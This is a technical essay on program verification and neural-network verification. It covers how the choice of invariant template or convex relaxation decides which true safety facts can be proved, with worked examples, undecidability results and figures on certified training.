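Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, go through the example Tony Hoare used in 1969 to introduce his proof rules for programs. The program divides x by y, both non-negative whole numbers. It starts with r = x and q = 0, and while y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, and each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y·q, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder.

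If y is 0, the loop never stops, but the proof remains valid because Hoare's original rules cover only what is true if the program finishes. The invariant multiplies two variables, so a tool that searches only linear formulas cannot find it.

### One loop and several templates

A loop starts with x = 0 and y = 0, and each pass sets y to y + x and then x to x + 1. The program reaches the states (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 6) and so on. After n passes, x = n and y = n(n − 1)/2. Suppose the state (2, 2) is unsafe. The program never reaches it, because x equals 2 only once, when y is 1.

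The simplest template is *intervals*, which bound each variable separately. Here, the strongest bounds they can give are x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. *Octagons* also allow bounds on the sum or difference of two variables, which adds x − y ≤ 1. A pass turns x − y into 1 − y, which is at most 1 because y ≥ 0.

*Convex polyhedra* allow any finite number of linear inequalities. They add 2x − y ≤ 3, 3x − y ≤ 6 and in general kx − y ≤ k(k + 1)/2 for every whole number k. The inequality for each k follows from the one for k − 1 at the previous pass. Together with x ≥ 0, these inequalities can exclude any whole-number state below the curve y = x(x − 1)/2.

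The unsafe state (2, 2) lies above the curve, on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3). Suppose an inequality ax + by ≤ c holds at both ends of this line. Then 0 ≤ c and 3a + 3b ≤ c, so 2a + 2b is at most two thirds of c, which is no more than c. The inequality therefore also holds at (2, 2). This applies to every linear inequality that is true of the reachable states, so no conjunction of them can exclude (2, 2).

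A polynomial equation can prove that a loop never reaches (2, 2) if it starts at (0, 0) and replaces (x, y) with (x + 1, y + x) on each pass. The template ax² + bx + cy = 0 holds at (0, 0) for any coefficients. After a pass, its left-hand side becomes ax² + (2a + b + c)x + cy + (a + b), which equals the original if 2a + c = 0 and a + b = 0. Choosing a = 1 gives b = −1 and c = −2, so the invariant is x² − x − 2y = 0, or 2y = x(x − 1). At (2, 2) the left side of the second form is 4 and the right side is 2, so the loop never reaches that state and the program is safe. Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna, in *Non-linear Loop Invariant Generation using Gröbner Bases*, give a general method for finding polynomial invariants by solving constraints on such coefficients.

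Polynomial equations also miss some facts, such as that x is never negative here. The unreachable state (−1, 1) satisfies 2y = x(x − 1) and every other polynomial equation that holds in all reachable states. If a polynomial p(x, y) is zero at (n, n(n − 1)/2) for every integer n ≥ 0, then p(n, n(n − 1)/2) is a polynomial in n with infinitely many roots, so it is zero for every n, including n = −1. The interval x ≥ 0 excludes this state.

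| Template | Strongest facts about the loop | (2, 0) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | missed | missed | missed | excluded |
| Octagons | also x − y ≤ 1 | excluded | missed | missed | excluded |
| Convex polyhedra | also 2x − y ≤ 3, 3x − y ≤ 6, … | excluded | excluded | missed | excluded |
| Polynomial equations | 2y = x(x − 1) | excluded | excluded | excluded | missed |

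Linear inequalities can exclude (2, 2) if the template also allows "or". For example, "x = 0 and y = 0, or x = 1 and y = 0, or x = 2 and y = 1, or x ≥ 3" is an inductive invariant that excludes it. But if every state off the curve were unsafe, no finite union of polyhedra would work, because one of them would have to contain infinitely many reachable states. Among any five of those states, two have a midpoint with whole-number coordinates. This midpoint is unsafe because the curve bends upwards, which puts the midpoint above it. The polyhedron would contain the midpoint too, since polyhedra are convex.

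Programs with arrays need another kind of template, because the number of cells may be unknown. For a loop that fills an array with zeros, the invariant is "for every k from 0 up to i − 1, cell k contains 0". *SMT-Based Array Invariant Generation* uses a template for such universally quantified formulas, and a solver has to find the coefficients of the template's linear expressions. A formula of this type can state that m is at least as large as every cell, but not that m equals some cell, which requires "there exists". A programmer can work around this by adding a variable p that records where the loop found m. The invariant then becomes "cell p contains m".

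### Finding the coefficients

Interval and octagon tools fix the left-hand sides of their inequalities in advance and compute only the bounds. *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving* (Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, 2003) treats all the coefficients as unknowns. For the loop above, its template would be c₁x + c₂y + d ≤ 0.

The method depends on *Farkas' lemma*. If a system of linear inequalities over the real numbers has a solution, then another linear inequality follows from it exactly when one can derive that inequality by multiplying the given ones by non-negative numbers, adding them and possibly loosening the constant. As with sums of squares, this turns a condition on infinitely many states into a search for a few multipliers.

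In our loop, the start condition requires d ≤ 0. After a pass, the left-hand side of the template becomes (c₁ + c₂)x + c₂y + c₁ + d. Farkas' lemma requires a multiplier μ ≥ 0 with

c₂ = μc₂, c₁ + c₂ = μc₁, c₁ + d ≤ μd.

If c₂ is not 0, the first equation gives μ = 1, and the second then gives c₂ = 0, a contradiction. So c₂ is 0, and the strongest invariant left is x ≥ 0. Any single inequality involving y can hold before a step and fail after it, because the next value of y depends on x. But if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 both hold before a step, both hold after it.

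These constraints are hard to solve because they contain products of unknowns, such as μc₁. Colón and his co-authors found that with more than one inequality at each program point, exact solutions were feasible only for the smallest systems. They suggested finding one inequality at a time and adding each to the known facts, which for our loop can yield x ≥ 0, then y ≥ 0, then x − y ≤ 1. Almost twenty years later, *Scalable Linear Invariant Generation with Farkas Lemma* (2022) still named scalability as the main bottleneck.

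The method can in principle find every linear inductive invariant of the chosen size. But as Colón and colleagues point out, a linear fact about a linear program may be provable only with non-linear or non-convex invariants. Suppose we add a variable z to our loop that starts at 0 and that the program sets to 1 if x and y are ever both 2. Then z ≤ 0 is always true, but any linear invariant contains the state (2, 2) with z = 0, and the next step from there sets z to 1. So no linear inductive invariant can prove z ≤ 0, even though z ≤ 0 is itself linear and fits the template.

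### When the template contains a proof and the tool misses it

*Abstract interpretation*, a widely used way of finding invariants, runs a program on sets of states instead of single states. The sets that the tool may use form its *abstract domain*, which serves as the template. The tool starts with the initial states and keeps adding states that another pass could reach until nothing changes. With intervals, this process may never end, since the range of x can grow from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on. Most tools therefore use *widening*, which drops any bound that keeps moving.

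Widening can miss a proof that the domain can express. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes a counter that starts at 0, sometimes goes up by 1, and returns to 0 when it would pass 42. The program checks that the counter is below 1000. The interval from 0 to 42 proves this, but widening jumps to "0 or more", and the usual correction afterwards doesn't recover a tight enough bound. If the user says that the counter may start anywhere from 0 to 42, the same analysis succeeds, although it has less information. In another of Monniaux's examples, the analysis loses a bound because the program has an extra variable that counts passes through the loop and affects nothing else.

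For the counter, an exact method avoids the problem by finding the smallest solution, 42, to an equation for the upper bound. So when an analysis with widening fails, the user can't tell from the failure alone whether to change the template or the search.

### Losing precision step by step

A domain can also lose information without any widening. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015), in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, consider a program that starts with x = 9 and subtracts 2 while x is positive. x takes the values 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the program always ends with x = −1. The smallest interval that contains these values runs from −1 to 9, and it also contains 0. The loop stops when x ≤ 0, so the analysis can show only that x ends between −1 and 0.

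In another program, x counts down from 9 to 0 while y counts up from 0. Intervals show only that y ends at 0 or more. Octagons can record that x + y is always 9, which shows that y ends at 9.

A domain is *complete* for a program if, for every set of starting states, the analysis gives the tightest description of the result that the domain contains. If the domain can also express a property exactly, any alarm about that property is real. Apart from two trivial domains, one that simplifies nothing and one whose only answer is "don't know", every domain whose sets a computer can handle is provably incomplete for infinitely many programs. It is also proved that no algorithm can list all the programs for which a non-trivial domain is complete, or all those for which it is incomplete.

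These theorems don't show how often incompleteness causes trouble in practice. An incomplete analysis may still prove the property that matters. In the first example, intervals prove that x ends at −1 or above. The theorems also don't rule out proving completeness for particular programs, and Giacobazzi and colleagues give proof rules for this.

Whether a domain can prove a fact can depend on how the programmer wrote the calculation. Let y = 2 and z = 3. The expressions y·z and y·(z − 1) + y are always equal, but a domain that records only whether each number is positive, negative or zero can prove that the first is positive and not the second. The sign of z − 1 depends on how large z is, which the domain doesn't record. A more precise domain doesn't always help, since it can be incomplete for a program on which a coarser one was complete.

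### How rich must the language be?

Suppose an invariant can be any formula in some logical language, rather than only one that fits a particular template. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, identified a condition under which Hoare's rules can prove every true statement of the form "if P holds before the program runs and the program finishes, then Q holds afterwards". The language must be *expressive*, meaning that for every formula P and every program, some formula describes exactly the states in which the program can finish when started in a state where P holds.

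Cook's proof uses this condition to construct loop invariants. The invariant describes every state the loop can reach after some finite number of passes, and expressiveness guarantees that a formula for this set exists. Whole-number arithmetic is expressive if it has both addition and multiplication, but not if multiplication is removed, because programs can still multiply by repeated addition. The loop above, for example, only adds, but no formula with just addition and order describes its reachable states exactly.

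The theorem assumes that the prover can use every true formula of the language as an axiom, but no algorithm can list all the true formulas of arithmetic. The result is therefore called *relative completeness*, meaning that the rules for programs are complete except where we can't prove the arithmetic they depend on. The theorem also does not provide a practical way to find the invariant.

Mitchell Wand showed in 1978 that a language can be too weak to express the invariant needed to prove a true fact about a program. His program, as described in Gumm's *Verifying incompleteness*, starts at an element marked R and repeatedly applies a function g until it reaches an element marked Z₀ or Z₁. In Wand's data structure, every run from R ends at Z₀. An invariant that proves this must hold at every element marked R, carry over from x to g(x) until the loop stops, and never hold at an element marked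 Z₁ but not Z₀. Wand proved that no formula in the language of this data structure meets all three conditions. The loop can apply g any number of times, but a single formula mentions it only a fixed number of times.

The data structure is artificial, and a language that could describe repeated application would contain the missing invariant. An inexpressive language also doesn't always cause a failure. Apt and Olderog report that Bergstra and Tucker found non-standard interpretations of arithmetic in which the language isn't expressive but Hoare's rules still prove every true statement about programs.

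### When no decidable invariant exists

A richer language brings a different problem, because a computer may be unable to work with the formulas. Blass and Gurevich (2001), in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, construct a program with one loop and three variables, all starting at 0. Its only arithmetic operations are adding 1, doubling, and halving with rounding down. The loop never ends, but every invariant that proves this is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every state whether it satisfies the invariant.

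An invariant for this program must contain every state the loop reaches from the start and exclude every state from which the loop would eventually end. Blass and Gurevich design the loop so that these two sets don't overlap but no algorithm can separate them. A decidable invariant would give an algorithm that separates them, so this program has no decidable invariant.

Intervals, polyhedra and polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients all describe decidable sets, so none of them, alone or in any finite combination, can prove that this loop runs forever. A neural-network barrier certificate with rational weights and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with 0) would also fail, as would any invariant that a language model produced and a computer could evaluate on every state.

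The set of reachable states is still an invariant, as it is for every safe system. A computer can list its members, and a formula with addition and multiplication can describe it. By Cook's theorem, one can then prove the program correct using Hoare's rules and true facts of arithmetic. Blass and Gurevich built the program to make a point about logic, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary software needs an undecidable invariant.

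### Can a tool at least find out whether an invariant exists?

It is often possible to decide whether a fixed template contains an invariant that proves a program safe. Tarski's method can do this if the program works on real numbers and the program, the property and the template all use only polynomials. This covers intervals, octagons and polyhedra with at most a given number of faces. A negative answer is more useful than a failed search because it proves that the template contains no suitable invariant. But Monniaux (2026) notes in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* that this kind of method doesn't scale, so people use other methods in practice.

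If the number of faces is unlimited, no algorithm can decide the question for all programs, even those that use only linear arithmetic. Monniaux described this as an open problem in the 2022 paper and settled it in September 2026, using a parabola much like the one in our example.

The proof starts from a *counter machine*, a simple computer that can run any algorithm, so no general method can predict whether it halts. Monniaux builds a program that simulates the machine. After t steps of the machine, the program sets two extra variables to the point (t, t(t + 1)/2) and then moves them back along the parabola to (0, 0). The program would enter the bad state only if they ended below (0, 0), which never happens, so it is safe whether or not the machine halts.

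If the machine halts, the program reaches only finitely many states, and Monniaux constructs a polyhedral invariant around them. If the machine runs forever, the points extend without limit to the right, and any polyhedron that contains them also contains a ray along which t keeps growing. The parabola eventually rises above this ray, so the polyhedron contains points below the parabola, and moving back from one of these leads to the bad state. A polyhedral invariant therefore exists exactly when the machine halts.

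It follows that some safe linear programs have no polyhedral invariant and that no algorithm can recognise all of them. When an invariant exists, a tool that tries every polyhedron will eventually find it, but until then the user can't tell whether to keep waiting. The proof needs six numerical variables. Whether a polyhedral invariant exists is decidable for programs with one variable, and decidability is still an open problem for two to five.

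Even when templates allow "or", it can be undecidable whether a suitable invariant exists. Monniaux reports that Fijalkow and colleagues proved this for finite unions of polyhedra, even when the program's steps are linear and unconditional, although they found decidable cases for simple loops. Padon and colleagues (2016) found that an algorithm can decide whether an invariant exists within some infinite families of universally quantified formulas, including families for programs that handle linked lists, but that the problem is undecidable without suitable restrictions.

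### Control software and learned controllers

The choice of template also matters for software that controls physical systems. Suppose each step of a control loop changes the state (x, y) to (0.7(x − y), 0.7(x + y)). This rotates the state 45 degrees about the origin and brings it about 1 per cent closer. The new value of x² + y² is 0.98 times the old one, so any disc centred on the origin is an inductive invariant, and the variables stay bounded.

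No interval invariant proves this. Suppose the state can lie anywhere in a box of width w and height h. After a step, x and y each range over an interval of length 0.7(w + h). For the new states to fit inside the box, this length must be at most w and at most h. Adding the two conditions gives 1.4(w + h) ≤ w + h, so the box can only be a single point. Octagons happen to work, because a regular octagon rotated by 45 degrees maps onto itself.

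Adjé and Magron (2014) point out in *Polynomial Template Generation using Sum-of-Squares Programming* that intervals often can't prove that a program's variables stay bounded, even though they look like the natural template for it. They note that Lyapunov functions provide useful templates instead, and they use sums of squares to search for a polynomial template that suits both the program and the property. Their test programs have at most four variables and polynomials of degree up to 3.

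A learned controller runs inside the same sort of loop. The code reads the sensors, calls the network, limits the output to an allowed range and sends it to the machine. However the network's weights were produced, a proof that the system stays safe over time needs an invariant for the whole loop. A network with ReLU activations computes a piecewise linear function. If the machine's response is also linear, the whole loop is a program with linear steps and branches, like those people analyze with intervals and polyhedra. A single network layer, before its activation function, can compute the step of our loop with the unsafe state (2, 2).

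The template can therefore influence which controllers people accept. Suppose training can produce any loop of the form (k(x − y), k(x + y)) with k > 0. The state stays bounded for every k up to about 0.707, but a proof using intervals works only for k up to 0.5. A team that uses intervals and retrains until the proof succeeds would reject every controller between these values, including ones that might perform better, and the final certificate would not show that the template caused the rejections.

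## Which true facts about neural networks do verifiers fail to prove?

A proof about a control loop with a learned controller relies on facts about the controller's network, such as the largest output it can produce for a given range of sensor readings. Neural-network verifiers try to prove such facts. For networks with ReLU activations, a verifier with unlimited time can prove or disprove any property whose input and output regions are described by linear inequalities. With limited time, verifiers rely on approximations, and no approximation of the usual kind can prove that some safe networks are safe. Researchers therefore also train networks to be easier to verify with these approximations, which makes the networks considerably less accurate.

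### What a verifier has to decide

A verifier receives a network, a region of inputs and a region of forbidden outputs. It must either find an input in the region that leads to a forbidden output or prove that none exists. In the most common query, the inputs are all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each colour value, and the forbidden outputs are those that change the network's answer. If the proof succeeds, the network is *locally robust* at that photograph.

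A small network from Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, will serve as an example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

a₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5
a₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The ReLUs turn a₁ and a₂ into u₁ = max(a₁, 0) and u₂ = max(a₂, 0), and the output is |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The network needs two more ReLUs for each absolute value, since |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0). Suppose outputs below 0.5 are forbidden.

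### Exact answers by splitting into cases

A ReLU is *active* when it passes its input on unchanged and *inactive* when it returns 0. Once we know which, the ReLU is a linear function. In the example, if either of the first two ReLUs is inactive, then u₁ or u₂ is 0, and the output is at least |0 − 1| = 1. If both are active, u₁ + u₂ equals −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The output is then at least (1 − u₁) + (1 − u₂), which is at least 1. The input (−1, 0) gives u₁ = u₂ = 0.5 and an output of exactly 1, so the true minimum is 1 and the network is safe.

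Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) automated this kind of argument in *Reluplex*. Their SMT solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time. If it repairs the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two branches, one where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input leads to a forbidden output.

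The method is complete because splitting on every ReLU leaves only linear inequalities, which simplex can decide. This guarantee assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program used floating-point numbers for speed. With n ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ branches, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Another exact method is to write the problem as a *mixed-integer program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input a lies between l and h, with l below 0 and h above 0. Its output u then satisfies

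u ≥ 0, u ≥ a, u ≤ hδ, u ≤ a − l(1 − δ),

where δ is 0 or 1. Setting δ = 1 forces u = a, and setting δ = 0 forces u = 0. The solver still has to find out which combinations of 0s and 1s are possible, so the number of cases can grow just as fast.

Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, and a benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues illustrates why it is so hard. The benchmark consists of 100 random logic puzzles, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer. Solving a puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, and the network can produce a certain output exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such puzzles, and no known method is fast on all of them.

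Most networks are far from the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex often had to split on only about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, because the bounds it derived settled the rest. In a test of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, it solved each one within 93 seconds. The optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general SMT solvers solved at most two each.

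Harder properties took much longer. One concerned the score a network gives to the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, with about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Because the method is complete, a long enough run would prove or disprove the property for those four.

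### Replacing the network with a convex set

A *convex relaxation* avoids the cases by allowing too much. In the mixed-integer program, let δ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two inequalities then combine into one, and what remains is the *triangle relaxation*:

- u ≥ 0
- u ≥ a
- u ≤ h(a − l)/(h − l).

If a is between −1 and 1, the third inequality is u ≤ (a + 1)/2. The permitted pairs (a, u) fill the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The real ReLU follows only the triangle's two lower sides. A ReLU whose input can't change sign is already linear, so it needs no relaxation.

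All the constraints are now linear, so a computer can find the lowest output they permit without trying cases. The method is sound because the constraints still permit everything the network can do. Versions that need less computation use looser constraints. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods, keep only one of the two lower inequalities for each ReLU. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each number in the network, like the interval template for programs.

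In the example, a₁ and a₂ both range from −3 to 2, so the third inequality becomes u ≤ 0.4(a + 3). At the input (−1, 0), both a₁ and a₂ are 0.5. The network's real values there are u₁ = u₂ = 0.5, but the relaxation allows values up to 1.4, including u₁ = u₂ = 1, which gives an output of 0. The verifier therefore can't prove that the output is at least 0.5, although the network's real output is never below 1.

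The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately. *Multi-neuron relaxations* treat several together, which gives verifiers tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues show that no multi-neuron relaxation that works layer by layer is tight enough for this network.

Their argument concerns the pairs (u₁, u₂) that the network can produce. These fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The input (−1, −1) produces the first tip and (−1, 1) the second. A convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. For the same reason, linear inequalities failed to exclude the state (2, 2) from the loop in the previous section.

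The later layers can't remove the point (1, 1) either. A layer-by-layer relaxation has constraints only between neighbouring layers, so at the absolute values, no constraint connects u₁ and u₂ to the inputs that produced them. Every layer-by-layer convex relaxation therefore gives this network a lower bound of 0 or less.

### How general is the barrier?

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the input-output pairs of a single ReLU, so no convex method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time can be tighter. Researchers call this limit the *single-neuron convex barrier*. It affects even the function max(x, y). *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) proves that for every ReLU network that computes this function, there is some box of inputs on which the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds.

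The triangle relaxation can't prove that the network y + max(x − y, 0) never exceeds 1 when x and y lie between 0 and 1. It gives an upper bound of 1.5. A person can see at once that the maximum is 1, because the network computes max(x, y), which never falls when x or y rises, so it is enough to check the corner (1, 1). The relaxation is less limited for functions of one variable. Baader and colleagues show that every such function that is convex and piecewise linear has a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Interval bounds can't do this even for |x|.

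Mao and colleagues extend the barrier to multi-neuron relaxations. For any polytope of inputs with more than one point and any number T, they construct a ReLU network for which even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum. They also prove that this error can be arbitrarily large relative to the range of the network's outputs, which scaling up the outputs could not achieve because it stretches the error and the range equally.

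Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the barrier, even if a method can handle a fixed fraction of them at once, such as 99 per cent. Mao and colleagues take a network that defeats the layer-by-layer method and insert layers that do nothing, until no group of that size connects the two parts that matter. Only a relaxation that spans the whole network is always exact, and computing it is at least as hard as the original problem. The result also holds for other common activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid and tanh. The researchers formalised all their proofs in Lean.

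These theorems prove that verifiers fail on some networks, but not that they fail on the networks people train. Baader and colleagues describe an earlier theorem showing that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function in such a way that even interval bounds are within ε of the exact ones. The barrier therefore depends more on the particular network than on the behaviour it produces. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

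### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range. If f is the output of the example network, clipping it from below gives 1 + max(f − 1, 0). Any relaxation that includes u ≥ 0 for a ReLU's output u can prove that this expression is at least 1.

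However, we can't know that the clipped network is equivalent to the original unless we already know that f is never below 1. The construction is circular in the same way as the barrier certificate that is 0 on the reachable states and 1 elsewhere. It becomes useful if the developer deploys the clipped network, because its design guarantees an output of at least 1 whatever f does.

Rewriting a network can also make its properties harder to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that does this for a given network and property by replacing ReLUs that never change sign in the input region with ones that do. The new network computes the same function and is equally safe, so a verifier's failure on either network may reflect only how the function is written.

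### Splitting the input region

Suppose we cut the example's input box in half at x₂ = 0. On the half where x₂ ≥ 0, a₂ − a₁ = 3x₂ is never negative, so u₂ is at least u₁. The pairs (u₁, u₂) that the network can produce now fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), with a single spike that ends at (0, 2). The smallest convex set that contains them is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), which doesn't contain (1, 1).

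The lowest output in this triangle is on the edge from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 2), where u₂ = 2 − 3u₁. The output along this edge is 2u₁ when u₁ is at least 1/3 and 2 − 4u₁ when u₁ is smaller, so the minimum is 2/3, at (1/3, 1). The other half of the box is the same with u₁ and u₂ swapped, so one cut raises the lower bound for the whole box from 0 to 2/3. This proves that the output is at least 0.5.

After the cut, even interval bounds are enough. On the half where x₂ ≥ 0, a₁ is at most 0.5, so |u₁ − 1| is at least 0.5. To get the exact minimum of 1, the verifier can instead split on the signs of a₁ and a₂. The triangle relaxation then gives a bound of 1 in all three cases: a₁ ≤ 0; a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0; and a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0.

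*Branch-and-bound* verifiers automate this process. They compute a relaxed bound for the whole region and stop if it proves the property. Otherwise they split the region or a ReLU and try again on each part. Like Reluplex, a verifier that can split on every ReLU is complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. A good relaxation, however, lets it settle most branches before splitting every ReLU.

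With a tighter relaxation, a verifier can split the problem into fewer parts. Mao and colleagues consider a network that computes the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1. A multi-neuron relaxation bounds the maximum exactly without splitting, while branch-and-bound with DeepPoly needs 2^(d−1) parts, or 524,288 for 20 numbers. For networks in general, though, the tightest multi-neuron relaxations take a lot of computation, so having fewer parts doesn't always save time.

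According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 verification competition combined branch-and-bound with fast bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that tries relaxations without splitting, proved 544. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed problems that a simple relaxation could prove.

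### Training networks to fit the relaxation

Developers can also change the network until the relaxation works. Suppose that in the example, training can replace the weight 1.5 on x₂ with any w ≥ 0, so that a₁ = −x₁ − wx₂ − 0.5 and a₂ = −x₁ + wx₂ − 0.5. The argument by cases still applies, so the output is at least 1 for every w. But without splitting, a proof that it is at least 0.5 works only for small enough w:

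| Method | Largest w for which the proof works |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.25 |
| Triangle relaxation | about 0.37 |
| Tightest layer-by-layer relaxation | 1 |
| Exact case splitting | no limit |

Training that rewards interval proofs would therefore push w from 1.5 down towards 0.25, even though safety doesn't require this change. The network would respond much less to x₂ and would make more mistakes if the task depended on x₂.

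*Certified training* does this deliberately and on a large scale. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains the main methods. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Certified training computes interval bounds for all images within ε of each training image, then uses them to calculate a *verified loss* that is at least as high as the loss on any of those images. Reducing the verified loss makes the network more robust, the intervals tighter, or both.

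Using the verified loss alone would sacrifice too much accuracy, so developers mix it with something else. The first interval-based method combined it with the ordinary loss. A newer one, MTL-IBP, uses

α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss),

where the adversarial loss is the loss on the worst image that an attack program could find. A higher α usually yields more proofs and fewer correct answers on unaltered images. Another method, SABR, computes intervals for a smaller box around the attack's result. Bounds for the smaller box prove nothing about the full region, but this doesn't make the final certificates unsound, because a complete verifier checks the trained network afterwards.

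Training on the adversarial loss alone also makes networks much harder to attack. But Kaulen and colleagues note that it doesn't produce networks with usable certificates, and that stronger attacks may still succeed.

The leading methods train with intervals, the coarsest of these relaxations. Jovanović and others, cited by Baader and colleagues, found that tighter relaxations make the training problem much harder to optimise. Networks trained with intervals therefore turn out better, even though intervals restrict which networks can do well. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might produce better networks, but they leave a practical method to future work.

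### What certified training costs

Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. An ε of 2/255 means that each colour value may change by up to 2 steps on a 0–255 scale. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no permitted alteration changes the network's answer.

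| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

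Ordinary networks have classified well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly for years. Some of the gap comes from their larger and more modern designs, but Kaulen and colleagues say that certifiably trained networks generally do far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. Their accuracy on these images falls steeply as ε grows. At 8/255, the certifiably trained networks misclassify more than 40 per cent of the unaltered images, and the verifier can certify only about a third of all images.

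Timeouts can affect which network appears more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard-width network has higher certified accuracy than the wide one. But if all the timed-out images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard-width network 72.62 per cent. The wide network might therefore be more robust, but a developer who chose by certified accuracy would reject it because it is harder to verify.

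Poor tuning has caused part of the loss of accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for good training settings and compared methods over the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, they improved the standard accuracy of one older method by nearly 6 percentage points over the best published results. But at 8/255, they found only marginal progress since the first interval-based methods from 2018.

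Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures tend to be too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose training settings using the same test images on which they report results. When the team chose the settings using separate images, every method did worse on the test images.

Recent improvements have been small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) introduces AD-CERT, a method that raises the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, SortNet, a different kind of network, still does better. SortNet has a *1-Lipschitz* design, which means its outputs can't change by more than its inputs do. If the top category's score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, no input change of up to ε can alter the answer, and the proof doesn't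 need to relax any ReLUs.

Verifiers also influence the design of more complex networks. For the competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Ladner and colleagues report that the team made these networks shallow and narrow and replaced their usual normalisation layers with a different kind. Each of the two resulting networks has fewer than 80,000 parameters and classifies about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

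## Which properties of a neural network can be stated at all?

The specification language determines whether a property can refer to more than one network, compare different inputs, or describe a network's internal values as well as its final outputs. Until 2026, the standard language could describe only one run of one network. That is enough to state that every image close to a given one gets the same answer, and more than 60 per cent of the problems in the 2026 verification competition involve similar properties.

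When a specification language can't express a property, people either drop the property or rebuild the system until the language can express it. Both can lead to a valid proof that leaves out what mattered.

### Properties of one run and of several

Alpern and Schneider defined a property as a set of acceptable runs, so each run passes or fails on its own. Researchers now call this a *trace property*, since "trace" is another word for run. For a single use of a network, a run is an input x and the output f(x).

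Monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never produce a smaller output, is not a trace property. Suppose one network always outputs 5 and another always outputs 3. Both are monotone, so a set of acceptable runs would have to include "input 1, output 5" from the first and "input 2, output 3" from the second. But a network with both runs isn't monotone.

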